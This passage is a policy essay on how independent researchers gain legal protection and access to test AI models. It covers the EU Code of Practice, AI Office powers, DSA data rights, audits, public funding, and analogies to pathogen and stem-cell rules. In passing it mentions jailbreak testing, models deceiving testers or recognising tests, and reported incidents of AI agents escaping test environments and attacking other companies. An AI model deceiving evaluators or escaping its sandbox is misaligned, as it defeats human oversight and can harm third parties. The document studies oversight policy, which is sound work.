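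That exemption is of limited help to someone testing a closed chatbot. It covers devices the researcher acquired lawfully or systems whose owner has agreed to the test, but the student's chatbot runs on the company's servers, and the company hasn't agreed. In 2024 NTIA asked the Register to interpret the exemption as covering some AI research, and she declined. A new exemption for AI wouldn't reopen the student's account either, because the Copyright Office has no power over a company's terms of service.

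### Which companies protect researchers?

Longpre and colleagues compared the policies of seven developers in March 2024. OpenAI had just extended its legal protection to "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of their proposal, which suggests that public pressure can change developers' policies.

| Developer | Protection for safety research in March 2024 | Did it publish an appeals process for suspended accounts? |
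|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some, though the limits were unclear | Yes |
| Cohere | Allowed stress tests, without an explicit legal promise | No |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No |
| Google | None | No |
| Inflection | None | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | Yes |

Companies may have changed these policies since, though Stanford HAI still found no comprehensive protection in 2025. A formal appeals process may also be of little use, as Southen's experience suggests. A promise that covers safety research may not cover every kind. A company could welcome tests of dangerous abilities and still ban someone who studies whether its model reproduces copyrighted pictures.

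In 2026 HackerOne, which runs programmes that invite outsiders to find flaws in companies' software, published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard text that AI companies can adopt. MSSP Alert's *HackerOne Addresses the Thorny Issue of Security Testing AI Systems* describes it as a framework of clear authorisation and legal protection for testers. HackerOne's customers can adopt it alongside the firm's safe harbour for ordinary software, which HackerOne published several years earlier and says companies have widely adopted.

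With a shared text, researchers would not have to interpret a different policy for every model. But it protects the student only if the company that owns the chatbot adopts it, and MSSP Alert names no AI developer that has. The article quotes industry analyst Rob Enderle, who sees the framework as a chance for security firms to sell testing services. Those firms can hire lawyers and negotiate permission for each job, so they have less to gain from a public promise than an academic who wants to test a model without asking its developer first.

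The EU's Code of Practice offers some evaluators protection from retaliation, but American researchers who test a model on their own initiative still depend mainly on each company's promises. Longpre and colleagues proposed voluntary commitments, which a company could withdraw, for example after a damaging paper. Legislation could prevent that. When the Copyright Office refused the exemption, it suggested that Congress might want to act, and the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law has urged researchers to press federal and state legislators for a safe harbour.

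A statute would have to cover suspensions as well as lawsuits to help the student much. If Congress only took away the company's right to sue, the company could still close her account on the first day. But a law that stopped companies from closing researchers' accounts would require someone to decide who counts as a researcher, and companies would probably fight over that definition.

### What if the test itself is a crime?

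Testing a model for child sexual abuse material is the clearest case where the law prohibits the research itself. US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly produce or possess sexual images of children, including computer-generated images indistinguishable from photographs of a real child. The law has no general exemption for research.

A researcher would normally test an image generator's safeguards by asking it for a prohibited image. If the model complies, she has found the kind of failure the public most needs to know about, but she also has an illegal image on her computer and could go to prison for it. Even if the model refuses, which shows only that the safeguard held once, she could be charged with attempting the crime.

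A safe harbour from the company can't solve this because, as Longpre and colleagues point out, a company can promise not to bring a civil lawsuit but can't promise that the government won't prosecute. The Department of Justice's policy on good-faith research doesn't help either, because it covers only charges under the CFAA. Longpre and colleagues recommend that governments publish clear guidelines for testing illegal content, and think that reliable protection from prosecution may require a statute.

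Researchers can test for the danger indirectly by checking whether a model produces both sexual images of adults and ordinary pictures of children. A model that does both may be able to combine them. But this doesn't show whether the developer's filter would catch the combination, which is usually what the researcher wants to know. A developer can also remove one of the two abilities, for instance by keeping sexual images out of the training data, and outsiders can legally check that the ability is gone.

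As a result, evaluators know less about one of the best-documented harms of open-weight image generators than about many speculative harms. A university cannot lawfully test whether an image generator will make pictures that criminals already make with similar tools, although it can lawfully test whether a chatbot will plan an imaginary cyberattack.

The British government proposed a different approach in November 2025. Its amendment to the Crime and Policing Bill would let ministers authorise AI developers and child-protection organisations, such as the Internet Watch Foundation, to test models for this material. The amendment would protect testers only after Parliament had passed it, ministers had written the detailed regulations and the government had authorised those testers. It isn't clear whether ministers have authorised anyone yet, so a British university shouldn't assume it can start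 testing.

Under the British plan, the government would choose the testers, much as companies choose approved users. That would exclude independent researchers, which is a serious drawback for most safety research but matters less here, because a few specialist organisations could test the main image generators and already have procedures for handling such material. Most researchers would also prefer not to see it. The American alternative is to rely on prosecutors not to bring charges, which few university lawyers would accept.

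### Would bad actors claim to be researchers?

A criminal who asks a chatbot for phishing emails can say that he is testing its safeguards. His prompts may look the same as a researcher's, and if the company leaves his account open while it investigates, he may get the emails. The Copyright Office also raised the concern that people who test a model on a company's servers without permission use expensive computing power, which could make it harder for the company to offer free or cheap services.

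Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour should protect people based on what they do rather than what they call themselves. A criminal who sends the phishing emails to real victims has broken the rules, so he gets no protection. This answer is convincing for lawsuits, because a court can look at the evidence months later, but less so for suspensions, because a company has to decide within hours whether to keep answering somebody's prompts.

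For suspensions, they propose that researchers register their projects in advance. The student would submit her name, university, account details, topic and timetable before she sent any prompts. If the company's filters flagged her account, staff could check whether the prompts matched the project. Suppose a company flags 10,000 accounts in a month, 100 of which belong to genuine researchers. If a tenth of the other 9,900 users falsely claimed to be researchers, it would receive:

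100 genuine claims + 990 false claims = 1,090 claims

Fewer than one claim in ten would be genuine, so the company would be foolish to take people at their word. But if it accepted only claims that matched an earlier registration confirmed by a university, it could quickly reject nearly all the false ones. It would still have to watch for stolen university accounts and for researchers who misuse their access.

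A company could also let universities or nonprofits approve researchers. Each institution would get its own API keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. Longpre and colleagues point to the University of Michigan, which acted as an intermediary when outside academics studied Meta's social media data. The company would no longer have to judge every applicant. But a university responsible for misuse may also become cautious and reject the same unusual projects that worried the company.

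The Knight First Amendment Institute, which published a shorter version of the proposal, also published an argument that the threat of suspension discourages honest researchers from looking for flaws that criminals are already exploiting. Criminals have less to lose from a ban because they can often buy another account. This is a good reason to protect researchers, but suspensions still make criminals spend time and money, and a company would lose that advantage if it stopped suspending anyone who claimed to be a researcher.

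How much risk a company should accept depends on what the researcher asks for. If a criminal poses as a researcher to get a few more phishing emails, the harm is probably small, since he could get similar text from an open-weight model. But if a model could help someone make a biological weapon, trusting the wrong person even once could be catastrophic. A company could reasonably let registered researchers test for phishing, bias and sycophancy straight away but require full vetting before anyone tested whether a model can help make weapons. Longpre and colleagues concede that their proposal needs more engagement with its critics and more evidence about these trade-offs. Registration also helps researchers without an institution least, since nobody can easily vouch for them.

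## Can regulation give outside researchers more access?

Regulation can require a developer to give outsiders access. The EU has gone furthest, with a code of practice for the companies that build the most capable models, investigative powers for its AI Office, and separate rules on platform data that now cover part of ChatGPT.

### What does the EU's Code of Practice promise evaluators?

The relevant chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), sets out one way for a company to meet the AI Act's duties on general-purpose AI (GPAI) models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show that it complies with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, and Meta refused.

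The Code asks for more outside testing than the Act does. Article 55 of the Act requires companies to evaluate very capable models and attack them to find weaknesses, but it doesn't mention outsiders. Recital 114, part of the explanatory preamble, allows either internal or independent external testing. A company that hasn't signed the Code could therefore argue that its own staff are enough. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president in charge of technology, went further than the text in November 2026, when she told journalists that the Act obliges companies to have external experts test these models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026).

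Signatories owe outside evaluators two kinds of access, one for the risk assessment before release and one for monitoring afterwards.

| | Before release | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Model versions | Whatever the evaluation needs, including the version with the fewest safeguards where appropriate | The most capable version on the market, and the matching version with the fewest safeguards |
| Internals | Activations, gradients and raw outputs where appropriate | The model's written reasoning, if available |
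| Background information | System prompt, relevant training data and past test results, as appropriate | None listed |
| Time | At least 20 business days for most evaluations | None specified |
| Cost | The company provides an adequate computing budget and engineering support | Access is free |
| Who picks the evaluators | The company | The company, using criteria it must publish |

An interpretability group would much prefer the first kind, because a company can provide the second through an ordinary API. A group that measures dangerous abilities could do a lot with either, since both can include the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, which companies otherwise give only to a few approved users.

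The Code also bars the company from "legal or technical retaliation", including lawsuits and account suspensions, against evaluators for testing a released model or publishing what they find. In return, evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as threats. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing flaws, which can normally delay publication by no more than 30 business days (about six weeks), compared with the 90 days that Longpre and colleagues proposed. The company can delay publication longer only in exceptional cases, such as when publishing would materially increase the risk.

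This is close to the safe harbour that American researchers have asked for, but it probably wouldn't help the doctoral student who sent 2,000 jailbreak prompts without asking anyone, because the protection appears in a passage about evaluators the company has selected. She could argue that she is an "independent external" evaluator, since the Code's definition covers anyone free of the company's money and control, but relying on that argument would be risky.

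### Where are the gaps in the Code?

The first gap is that the Code's glossary doesn't define "adequate", the word the Code uses for the access evaluators are owed. The glossary does define "appropriate", as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing systemic risk. Suppose a company gives an evaluator API access to a model with its filters off, and the evaluator asks for activations to check whether the model has detected that it is being tested. The company could reply that the API is adequate and that sharing activations would put the model's security at risk. The AI Office could disagree, but the evaluator has no obvious way to make it decide.

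Access under the Code is also limited to research on systemic risks, which is only part of safety research. The Code names four systemic risks that every signatory must consider: loss of control, large-scale hacking, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Research on deception fits under loss of control. A researcher studying whether a hiring model treats women unfairly would have to persuade the company that this is a systemic risk too.

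Signatories can skip external evaluation in two cases. The first is when a new model is no riskier than an older model that counts as safe. The new model must score no higher on relevant tests, apart from small differences that don't affect the risk. This shouldn't exempt the frontier models that outside researchers most want to examine. The second is when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. It must start looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and if it finds no one, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. Companies can use this exception more often when there are fewer qualified evaluators.

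To qualify to test a model before release, an evaluator needs expertise in the particular risk, experience testing models, proper information security and a willingness to sign a confidentiality agreement. A well-funded nonprofit can meet all these requirements, but a professor with two students might have the expertise and lack the security.

### What can the AI Office demand?

The AI Office has two main ways to learn about a model. It can request documents and information, according to the European Commission's *Article 91* page. Each request must state its legal basis, purpose and deadline, and warn of possible fines for incorrect or misleading answers, as Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains. The AI Office can also test the model if the answers aren't enough or to investigate systemic risks, and it can appoint independent experts to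 run the tests, according to the European Commission's *Article 92* page.

The European Commission set out the details in July 2026 in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026). Under the regulation, the Commission can demand access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure, and to anything else the developer's own employees can reach. It can require the developer to switch off logging so that the developer can't watch the tests. It can also set a deadline and a minimum connection speed, which would stop a developer from technically complying by providing a very slow API.

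This is far more than any outside researcher gets today, and university groups may be well placed to use it. When the Commission judges an expert's independence, it must consider any contracts with AI developers over at least the previous 12 months, including developers not under investigation. Apollo Research, which has tested models for Anthropic, would therefore have to explain that work even if the Commission wanted it to examine a Google model. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert, but an academic who has never worked for a developer can show independence more easily. The Commission can recruit through an open call, keep a list of approved experts or appoint members of its scientific panel directly.

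However, these experts work for the Commission, which chooses the model and the question. They must keep business secrets confidential, and the regulation's provisions on experts don't give them a right to publish. An interpretability researcher might get to examine Claude's activations for the first time and then be unable to describe them in a paper.

### What has the AI Office done so far?

The AI Office could not use these powers against developers of general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. In May, it still relied on developers to give access voluntarily. OpenAI offered the Commission access to GPT-5.5 Cyber, but the Commission had not gained access to Mythos after four or five meetings with Anthropic, as The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports.

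The AI Office sent its first information requests within weeks of getting its powers. Mätzler dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's article gives 29 August, but at least some must have gone out earlier. Borak (2026) reported on 26 August, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that more than 30 companies in the US, Europe and Asia had received them. Many of the questions were about copyright and training data. Companies whose models pose systemic risk also had to answer questions about safety, including how they use independent evaluators.

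The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026) describes such requests as preliminary to a possible formal investigation. By early November, the companies had replied and the AI Office was analysing the answers. On 6 November it sent OpenAI and Anthropic more questions, about incidents in which their agents had escaped test environments and attacked other companies. Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, although the companies had also filed reports. ECO quotes her as saying investigations are possible, but she didn't announce one or any use of outside experts.

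The AI Office has used Article 91 at least twice and, as far as its public statements show, has not yet used Article 92. That is a normal pace for a regulator in its first months, but no outside researcher has gained access to a model this way.

Nor can a researcher easily force the issue. Suppose a signatory promises free access, publishes its criteria and then turns down every university that applies. The AI Office has three channels for reports, which Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026) describes:

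- The general complaints tool is open to anyone, but it excludes complaints about the duties of general-purpose model providers.
- A second channel does cover those duties, but only for companies that build products on somebody else's model.
- The whistleblower tool is for people with a professional connection to the developer, such as employees and contractors.

A contractor who had tested the model could probably use the whistleblower tool, but a professor whom the company had turned away fits none of the three. The professor could still write to the AI Office, but the office would have no particular duty to answer.

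### What happened when the EU gave researchers a right to platform data?

Social media researchers have already been through a similar argument over access. For years, many of them relied on CrowdTangle, a Meta tool that showed how posts spread on Facebook and Instagram, and on free access to Twitter's API. Twitter, now X, ended free access in 2023 and raised the price of large-scale access to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Meta closed CrowdTangle in August 2024 and replaced it with a library that researchers have to apply to use.

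Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) was supposed to make researchers less dependent on such favours. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must let qualifying researchers use public data. They must also give "vetted" researchers internal data to study systemic risks, such as harm to children or elections. A national regulator vets the applicants, who must be affiliated with a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, be able to keep the data secure and publish their results free of charge.

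The law didn't stop Meta from closing CrowdTangle, even though the right to public data already applied to the company. Enforcement was also slow. In October 2025 the Commission reached the preliminary view that Meta and TikTok had made it too burdensome to request public data, leaving researchers with partial or unreliable data. In December, more than two years after the duty began to apply to the largest platforms, it fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers. Vetted researchers have been able to apply for internal data only since 29 October 2025, when the detailed rules took effect.

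ChatGPT is the first AI chatbot to come under the DSA's rules on data for researchers, though the law's general duties already applied to it. The European Commission classified it as a very large search engine on 31 August 2026 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI counted about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search function in the EU, more than three times the threshold for this classification, according to Search Engine Journal (*ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply and could face fines of up to 6% of its worldwide revenue if it doesn't. The Commission will supervise ChatGPT together with the Irish regulator (Business Standard, *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA*).

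Researchers could use this to ask questions that API access can't answer. With an API, they can find out what ChatGPT replies to a teenager who mentions self-harm, but not how many teenagers do this or what share of them see a helpline number. OpenAI has that information, and a vetted researcher could request some of it.

It is unclear how much access outside researchers will get. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, point out that the new duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, which only some of its users use. A teenager's long conversation about self-harm might never involve a web search, and OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't cover it. Conversations with a chatbot are also more private than most Facebook posts, so a regulator might release only totals. Mondaq's *When A Chatbot Becomes A Search Engine* predicts that companies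 offering other assistants with web search will watch the case closely, because the Commission looked at what the service does rather than what OpenAI calls it.

None of this gives researchers access to model weights or to a version of the model without safeguards. The DSA's process for granting access is still worth copying, because the researcher chooses the question and a public body, not the company, decides who qualifies.

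### Are audits a substitute for open research?

US lawmakers have put more emphasis on audits. Illinois will require large developers to have independent safety audits from 2028. California's SB 53 doesn't require audits, but it makes large developers disclose how far they involved third-party evaluators in assessing catastrophic risks. In September 2026, Anthropic and then OpenAI voluntarily promised to embed outside evaluators, who would have continuing access inside the company instead of a week with a finished model.

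An evaluator who sees a model only just before launch can't tell what the company noticed during training, or whether it tested ten versions and showed the evaluator the best one. Embedding evaluators could solve this problem. But when a company promises this voluntarily, the access evaluators get depends on the contract that follows, as OpenAI's restrictions on Apollo show.

| Route | Who chooses the outsider | Deepest access | Can the outsider publish? |
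|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code, after release | The company | A version with the fewest safeguards | Yes, normally after a delay of up to 30 business days |
| Article 92 of the AI Act | The European Commission | Weights and anything employees can reach | No stated right, and secrets stay confidential |
| Article 40 of the DSA | A national regulator | Internal platform data | Yes, and the results must be free to read |
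| Embedded evaluators | The company | Whatever the agreement allows | Whatever the agreement allows |

Audits and research have different aims, even when the same people do both. An auditor checks whether a particular company has done what it should with a particular model, while a researcher usually wants to know why models behave as they do and whether other models do the same. The company paying for an audit doesn't need the researcher's findings and may not want its competitors to have them.

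Confidentiality also prevents other people from finding mistakes in an audit. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model almost never sabotages its work, but the test was so artificial that the model recognised it as a test. If the auditor publishes the prompts and method, an outside researcher can repeat the test in a more realistic setting and might get a different result. Nobody can do that if the report is confidential and the company publishes only one reassuring sentence from it.

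The Code deals with part of the problem. Before release, a signatory must send the AI Office a report with any available findings from outside evaluators, who keep control over publication as far as their confidentiality agreements allow. The report must also contain at least five random samples of the model's behaviour from each relevant evaluation. Five is a small number. If a model deceives its tester in 2% of runs, the chance that all five samples look innocent is:

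0.98^5 ≈ 90%

The company must add any runs that materially inform the understanding of a risk. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample, but outside researchers can't. The public gets only a summary, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. The company can remove commercial secrets and anything that would weaken its safeguards from that summary.

Because auditors keep what they see confidential, a company can show them an unreleased model, a list of its security failures or the prompts that defeat its filters. Few companies would show these to someone who was free to publish them. A sensible system would therefore have both audits and open research, and a legal duty to hire auditors should not be counted as opening a model to outside research.

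### How much public money is there?

Governments can also help researchers by paying for hardware and staff, which requires nothing from developers. The sums vary widely, and some of the best-known schemes are still mostly plans.

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) is meant to give American academics computing power, data and models. A federal task force estimated in January 2023 that a full version would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation started a much smaller pilot a year later, with computing time from government agencies and donations from companies. In 2025 it invited bids to run a permanent operations centre, offering up to $35 million over five years. The centre would coordinate computing power that others provide, so its budget isn't directly comparable to the task force's estimate.

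California's SB 53 set up a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would support safe and equitable AI, among other aims. The group's report is due by 1 January 2027. Safety researchers can't use CalCompute yet, and SB 53 contains no money for the cluster. Even the planning depended on the legislature funding it separately.

Britain has made more direct grants for safety research. The AI Security Institute's first round of Systemic Safety Grants, announced in October 2024, offered £4 million in awards of up to £200,000. The maximum award would roughly cover the chips needed to run the largest Llama 3.1 model, leaving little to pay a researcher. The institute's larger Alignment Project began in July 2025 with £15 million and individual grants of up to £1 million. By February 2026 it had grown to about £27 million and chosen its first 60 or so projects.

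Even this money isn't entirely independent of the companies. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud business were among the Alignment Project's first backers, and OpenAI joined later. Because a government institute picks the projects, a researcher with such a grant has less reason to worry about offending a developer than one the developer pays directly. But the fund would shrink if the companies stopped contributing.

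Public computing power mainly helps people who study open-weight models, because it doesn't give researchers access to closed ones. Access rights can let a small group test a closed model, but the group may have nobody available to do the work. The Code's offer of free access covers queries but doesn't pay the evaluator's salary.

### Has regulation helped outside researchers so far?

Some of the new access probably wouldn't exist without regulation. OpenAI had no commercial reason to offer European academics its internal search data, and Anthropic didn't give the Commission access to Mythos when compliance was optional. The Code's protection from retaliation is also broader than anything the seven developers in Longpre and colleagues' comparison offered in 2024.

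There is much less evidence that researchers have gained more access in practice. Outside evaluators had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, after it had signed the Code and the duties had begun to apply. That is awkward for the Code's supporters, though Anthropic might reply that the Code's 20 business days are an example and not a minimum, or that the model was no riskier than an earlier one. The AI Office couldn't fine anyone at the time, so companies may behave differently now. Charnock and colleagues' finding that evaluators often had only black-box access also dates from before enforcement, and nobody has published a comparable review since August.

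A shortage of evaluators could limit the benefit even if every company cooperates. The independent experts who led the drafting of the Code assumed that it would apply to between 5 and 15 companies, according to their statement in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Suppose ten companies each release three major models a year, and an outside team spends 20 business days on each of the four named risks:

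10 × 3 × 4 × 20 = 2,400 team-days

If a team works 220 days a year, this would keep about 11 specialist teams busy all year, with no time for their own research. Few organisations outside the companies and governments can do this work. Those that can would spend more time on compliance and would hire some people from university groups. A duty to use outside evaluators could therefore reduce open research for a few years, until more people had trained for the work.

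The regulator is short of people too. The drafters wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff and the whole AI Act team to 200. They complained that the Commission recruited too slowly to compete for technical experts with the UK's institute, which pays them well above normal government salaries. KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* reports that the AI Office was adding 38 people as enforcement began. They have to handle copyright, deepfakes and illegal images as well as access for evaluators.

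Evaluators also depend on the companies they test. The Code requires them to have no "financial, operational, or management dependence" on the developer. A strict reading would exclude a small firm that gets half its income from OpenAI, while a loose reading would allow it if the contract left it free to reach its own conclusions. The strict reading makes the findings more credible but leaves fewer evaluators, which makes it easier for a company to report that it couldn't find one. Public funding for evaluators would ease this trade-off better than tighter wording, because a firm with a government grant can afford to lose a client.

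Developers' worries about security are the best reason to keep some limits. An evaluator with an unreleased model without safeguards has what a thief would want. The Code requires background checks on anyone who might be able to read or change unreleased weights, and the duty to give evaluators access doesn't override this. The Commission faces the same problem. When a Politico journalist asked in May how it would protect a model it had access to, its spokesman gave no details. The July regulation requires experts to maintain security protocols, but it also lets the Commission turn off the developer's logs. Turning them off keeps the developer from studying the tests, but it also removes one way to notice that somebody is copying the model.

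A company could still use security as an excuse to refuse access. Outsiders can't easily judge whether a refusal to share activations protects the model or the company's reputation, and only the AI Office can compare what different companies allow. If Google lets evaluators measure activations on its own premises and another company claims this is impossible, the second company would need to justify that claim.

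The Code's duties also apply mainly to models that a company places on the EU market. Anthropic told the UK institute that no organisation outside the United States had access to Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. If so, European researchers may have had no claim to test it, however dangerous it was. A developer that finds the EU's access rules too demanding can release its strongest model elsewhere first, though it would give up European customers in the meantime.

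The AI Office will soon have better evidence on outside access than anyone else. Signatories must describe in their reports what access and resources they gave outside evaluators, or explain why they used none. Without revealing trade secrets, the AI Office could publish aggregate figures on how many models had an outside evaluation, how many days the evaluations lasted, and how often the evaluators saw more than the model's answers. If the typical evaluation of a frontier model lengthened from one week to four after August 2026, it would be reasonable to attribute much of the increase to enforcement.

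## What did similar controls do to research in other fields?

AI rules are too new for anyone to have studied their effects on research over several years. But the US has restricted other sciences, and in two cases researchers later measured the results. After 2001 the government limited who could handle dangerous pathogens, and it also limited federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells. Export controls on encryption in the 1990s led to a famous lawsuit, but there is much less evidence of how they affected the amount of research.

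Four tests help to judge how well each case fits AI.

| Test | Dangerous pathogens | Embryonic stem cells | Encryption software | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can people copy it? | Yes, by growing it in a laboratory | Yes, by growing it, with some skill | Yes, in seconds | Open weights, yes; closed weights, only by theft |
| Do private companies control it? | Mostly not | Partly, through a US patent | Not when academics write their own | Closed models, yes |
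| Are there substitutes abroad? | Yes, and many pathogens occur in nature | Yes, in a handful of laboratories at first | Yes | Yes, mainly Chinese open-weight models |
| How fast does the field move? | Over years | Over years | Over years | Over months |

None of the three cases matches AI on every test, and the biggest difference is private control of the models. A microbiologist who passed the government's checks could grow anthrax in her own laboratory, but an interpretability researcher with government approval would still need Anthropic's permission to study Claude's internals.

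### Dangerous pathogens after 2001

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with microbiology training and ties to a white supremacist group, ordered three vials of plague bacteria by phone. He used a false letterhead to pass off his home as a laboratory. No law prohibited him from having the bacteria, so prosecutors charged him with fraud. Congress responded, and from 1997 laboratories had to register before they sent or received a listed pathogen, but not if they merely kept one (Morse, *Pathogen Security*, 2015). When letters containing anthrax killed five people in 2001, the FBI asked for a list of laboratories that held anthrax bacteria, and the list it got was probably incomplete.

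The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 barred several categories of people, including anyone convicted of a serious crime, from possessing pathogens on a government list. The Bioterrorism Preparedness Act of 2002 required laboratories to register any they held, and required everyone with access to pass a government security check.

In *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*, Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010) looked for signs of damage by comparing published papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that the rules didn't cover. By most measures, research on the two restricted pathogens grew after 2002. Scientists published more papers each year, the number of authors rose, and newcomers joined faster. More organisations took part, and they collaborated more. The approved institutions did not become gatekeepers for everyone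 else, though many people had expected a few of them to.

The results for foreign collaboration were mixed. American scientists wrote more papers with foreign colleagues about Ebola, but fewer about anthrax when the work didn't use live, virulent bacteria. The decline is surprising because the rules were strictest for people who had the live bacteria. It may be a chilling effect, but paper counts can't show why collaborations ended.

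Dias and colleagues found two clear harms. Authors entered and left the field at a higher rate than before, which didn't happen in *Klebsiella* research. Each paper also cost two to five times as much, based on the number of papers relative to the research money awarded. Elizabeth Casman, one of the study's authors, gave the anthrax figures to The Scientist for *Biosecurity laws hobble research*, and Morse gives the other two pairs. The last three columns are calculated from these figures.

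| Subject | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Cost per paper before | Cost per paper after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not restricted) | 26 | 17 | $38,000 | $59,000 | 1.5 times |

The *Klebsiella* figures show that papers were getting more expensive anyway. If the cost of anthrax and Ebola papers would otherwise have risen at the same rate, the remaining increases are:

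Anthrax: 5.7 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 3.7 times
Ebola: 2.3 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 1.5 times

(The divisions use unrounded figures.) Even these increases probably aren't entirely due to the laws. The government put a lot of new money into biodefence after the anthrax letters, and a grant that pays for a secure building or trains a newcomer produces few papers at first. Morse also doubts that regulation alone explains the rise.

Some losses don't appear in counts of papers. In case studies hosted by Pandora Report (2018), people who worked under the rules described abandoned projects, lost training and institutions that gave up the ability to do such work. Nobody measured how common this was. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student in Connecticut who faced prison and large fines for keeping anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. A case like his could frighten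 other students away from the subject, but the new money was attracting people at the same time.

Approved-user access to AI models looks a lot like the pathogen rules, which offer fairly encouraging evidence about vetting. By the end of 2012 the pathogen scheme covered more than 400 facilities and 13,000 people, compared with the roughly 200 organisations that Anthropic had invited to Project Glasswing by June 2026. The pathogen scheme also had narrow limits on nationality, excluding citizens of countries that the State Department considered sponsors of terrorism, unless they were permanent US residents. Students from China, India or Britain, like those in the imaginary AI laboratory described earlier, could all have met the nationality condition, but each would have needed a licence under the June 2026 letter.

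The comparison is weakest on funding, because anthrax research grew while the government was paying for much more of it, and a government that restricts an AI model doesn't have to fund more research on it. If an outside group must hire a security officer to qualify for access and its grant doesn't increase to cover the salary, it will have less money for research. A registered laboratory could also keep its anthrax for as long as it followed the rules, whereas a developer can retire a closed model halfway through a study.

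Like pathogen research, AI safety research is growing fast for reasons unrelated to regulation. A new restriction could do real harm without stopping that growth, so a rising number of papers would be poor evidence that the restriction was harmless.

### Embryonic stem cells

In 1998 James Thomson and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, which can turn into any type of cell in the body. The work was controversial because isolating the cells meant destroying embryos. In August 2001 President Bush announced a compromise. Federal grants could pay for research on cell lines that already existed, but not for creating or studying new ones. Scientists could still create and study new lines with private or state money if their state allowed it.

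Most of the existing stem cell lines turned out to be contaminated with mouse cells, which made them of little use for medical treatments. Scientists who wanted newer lines had to raise private money and keep the work physically separate from anything federally funded. *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, an article in The Scientist, reports Fred Gage of the Salk Institute as saying that he was limiting his work in the field because these arrangements took so much time.

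Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured what happened to American research. They took 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells from a government report of June 2001 and compared how often American and foreign authors later cited them. A citation suggests that somebody is building on the work.

That comparison alone would be misleading, because other countries were catching up with the US in many sciences. Furman and colleagues therefore needed a second field to show what would have happened without the policy. They chose RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Its breakthrough also came in the US in 1998, and scientists considered it about as important. Laboratories rarely did both kinds of work, which matters because the policy would have affected the comparison group too if stem-cell researchers had moved into RNA interference.

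Some invented numbers show how the method works. Suppose American and foreign authors each cite the main papers in both fields 100 times a year before the policy. A few years later, the annual citations are:

| Field | By American authors | By foreign authors | American citations as a share of foreign ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem cells | 120 | 250 | 48% |
| RNA interference | 200 | 250 | 80% |

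American stem-cell research has grown, but it has reached only 48% of the foreign level when it should have reached 80%. It is therefore 40% below where it should be (48 ÷ 80 = 60%). Furman and colleagues used a more elaborate statistical model, which also allowed for each paper's age and for some papers attracting more citations than others.

They found a large shortfall that later shrank.

| Period | Shortfall in American stem-cell research |
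|---|---|
| 2001 | 51% |
| 2002 to 2003 | 59% |
| 2004 to 2007 | 29% |

By 2007 the gap was no longer statistically significant. That doesn't show a full recovery, but the trend was clearly upward.

The 25 leading American research universities recovered almost completely after 2003, while other American institutions recovered only partly. A rich university could turn to private donors. Harvard founded a stem-cell institute in 2004, and donors gave it about $50 million within two years. By comparison, the federal government spent only about $24 million on human embryonic stem-cell research nationwide in 2005. State funding doesn't explain the start of the recovery, because the first state grants for research projects came in December 2005.

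Working with foreign researchers also helped. The number of papers by Americans alone fell the most, while the number Americans wrote with foreign colleagues fell in 2001 but was unaffected after that.

These results call for caution because the policy can't have caused much of the 51% shortfall in 2001. It was announced in August, and projects took six months to a year to get from start to publication. Furman and colleagues suggest that scientists were already holding back after the 2000 election, when nobody knew what Bush would allow and the government had stopped considering grant applications. That is plausible, but papers from early 2001 must have come mostly from projects that began before the election, so something else may have contributed.

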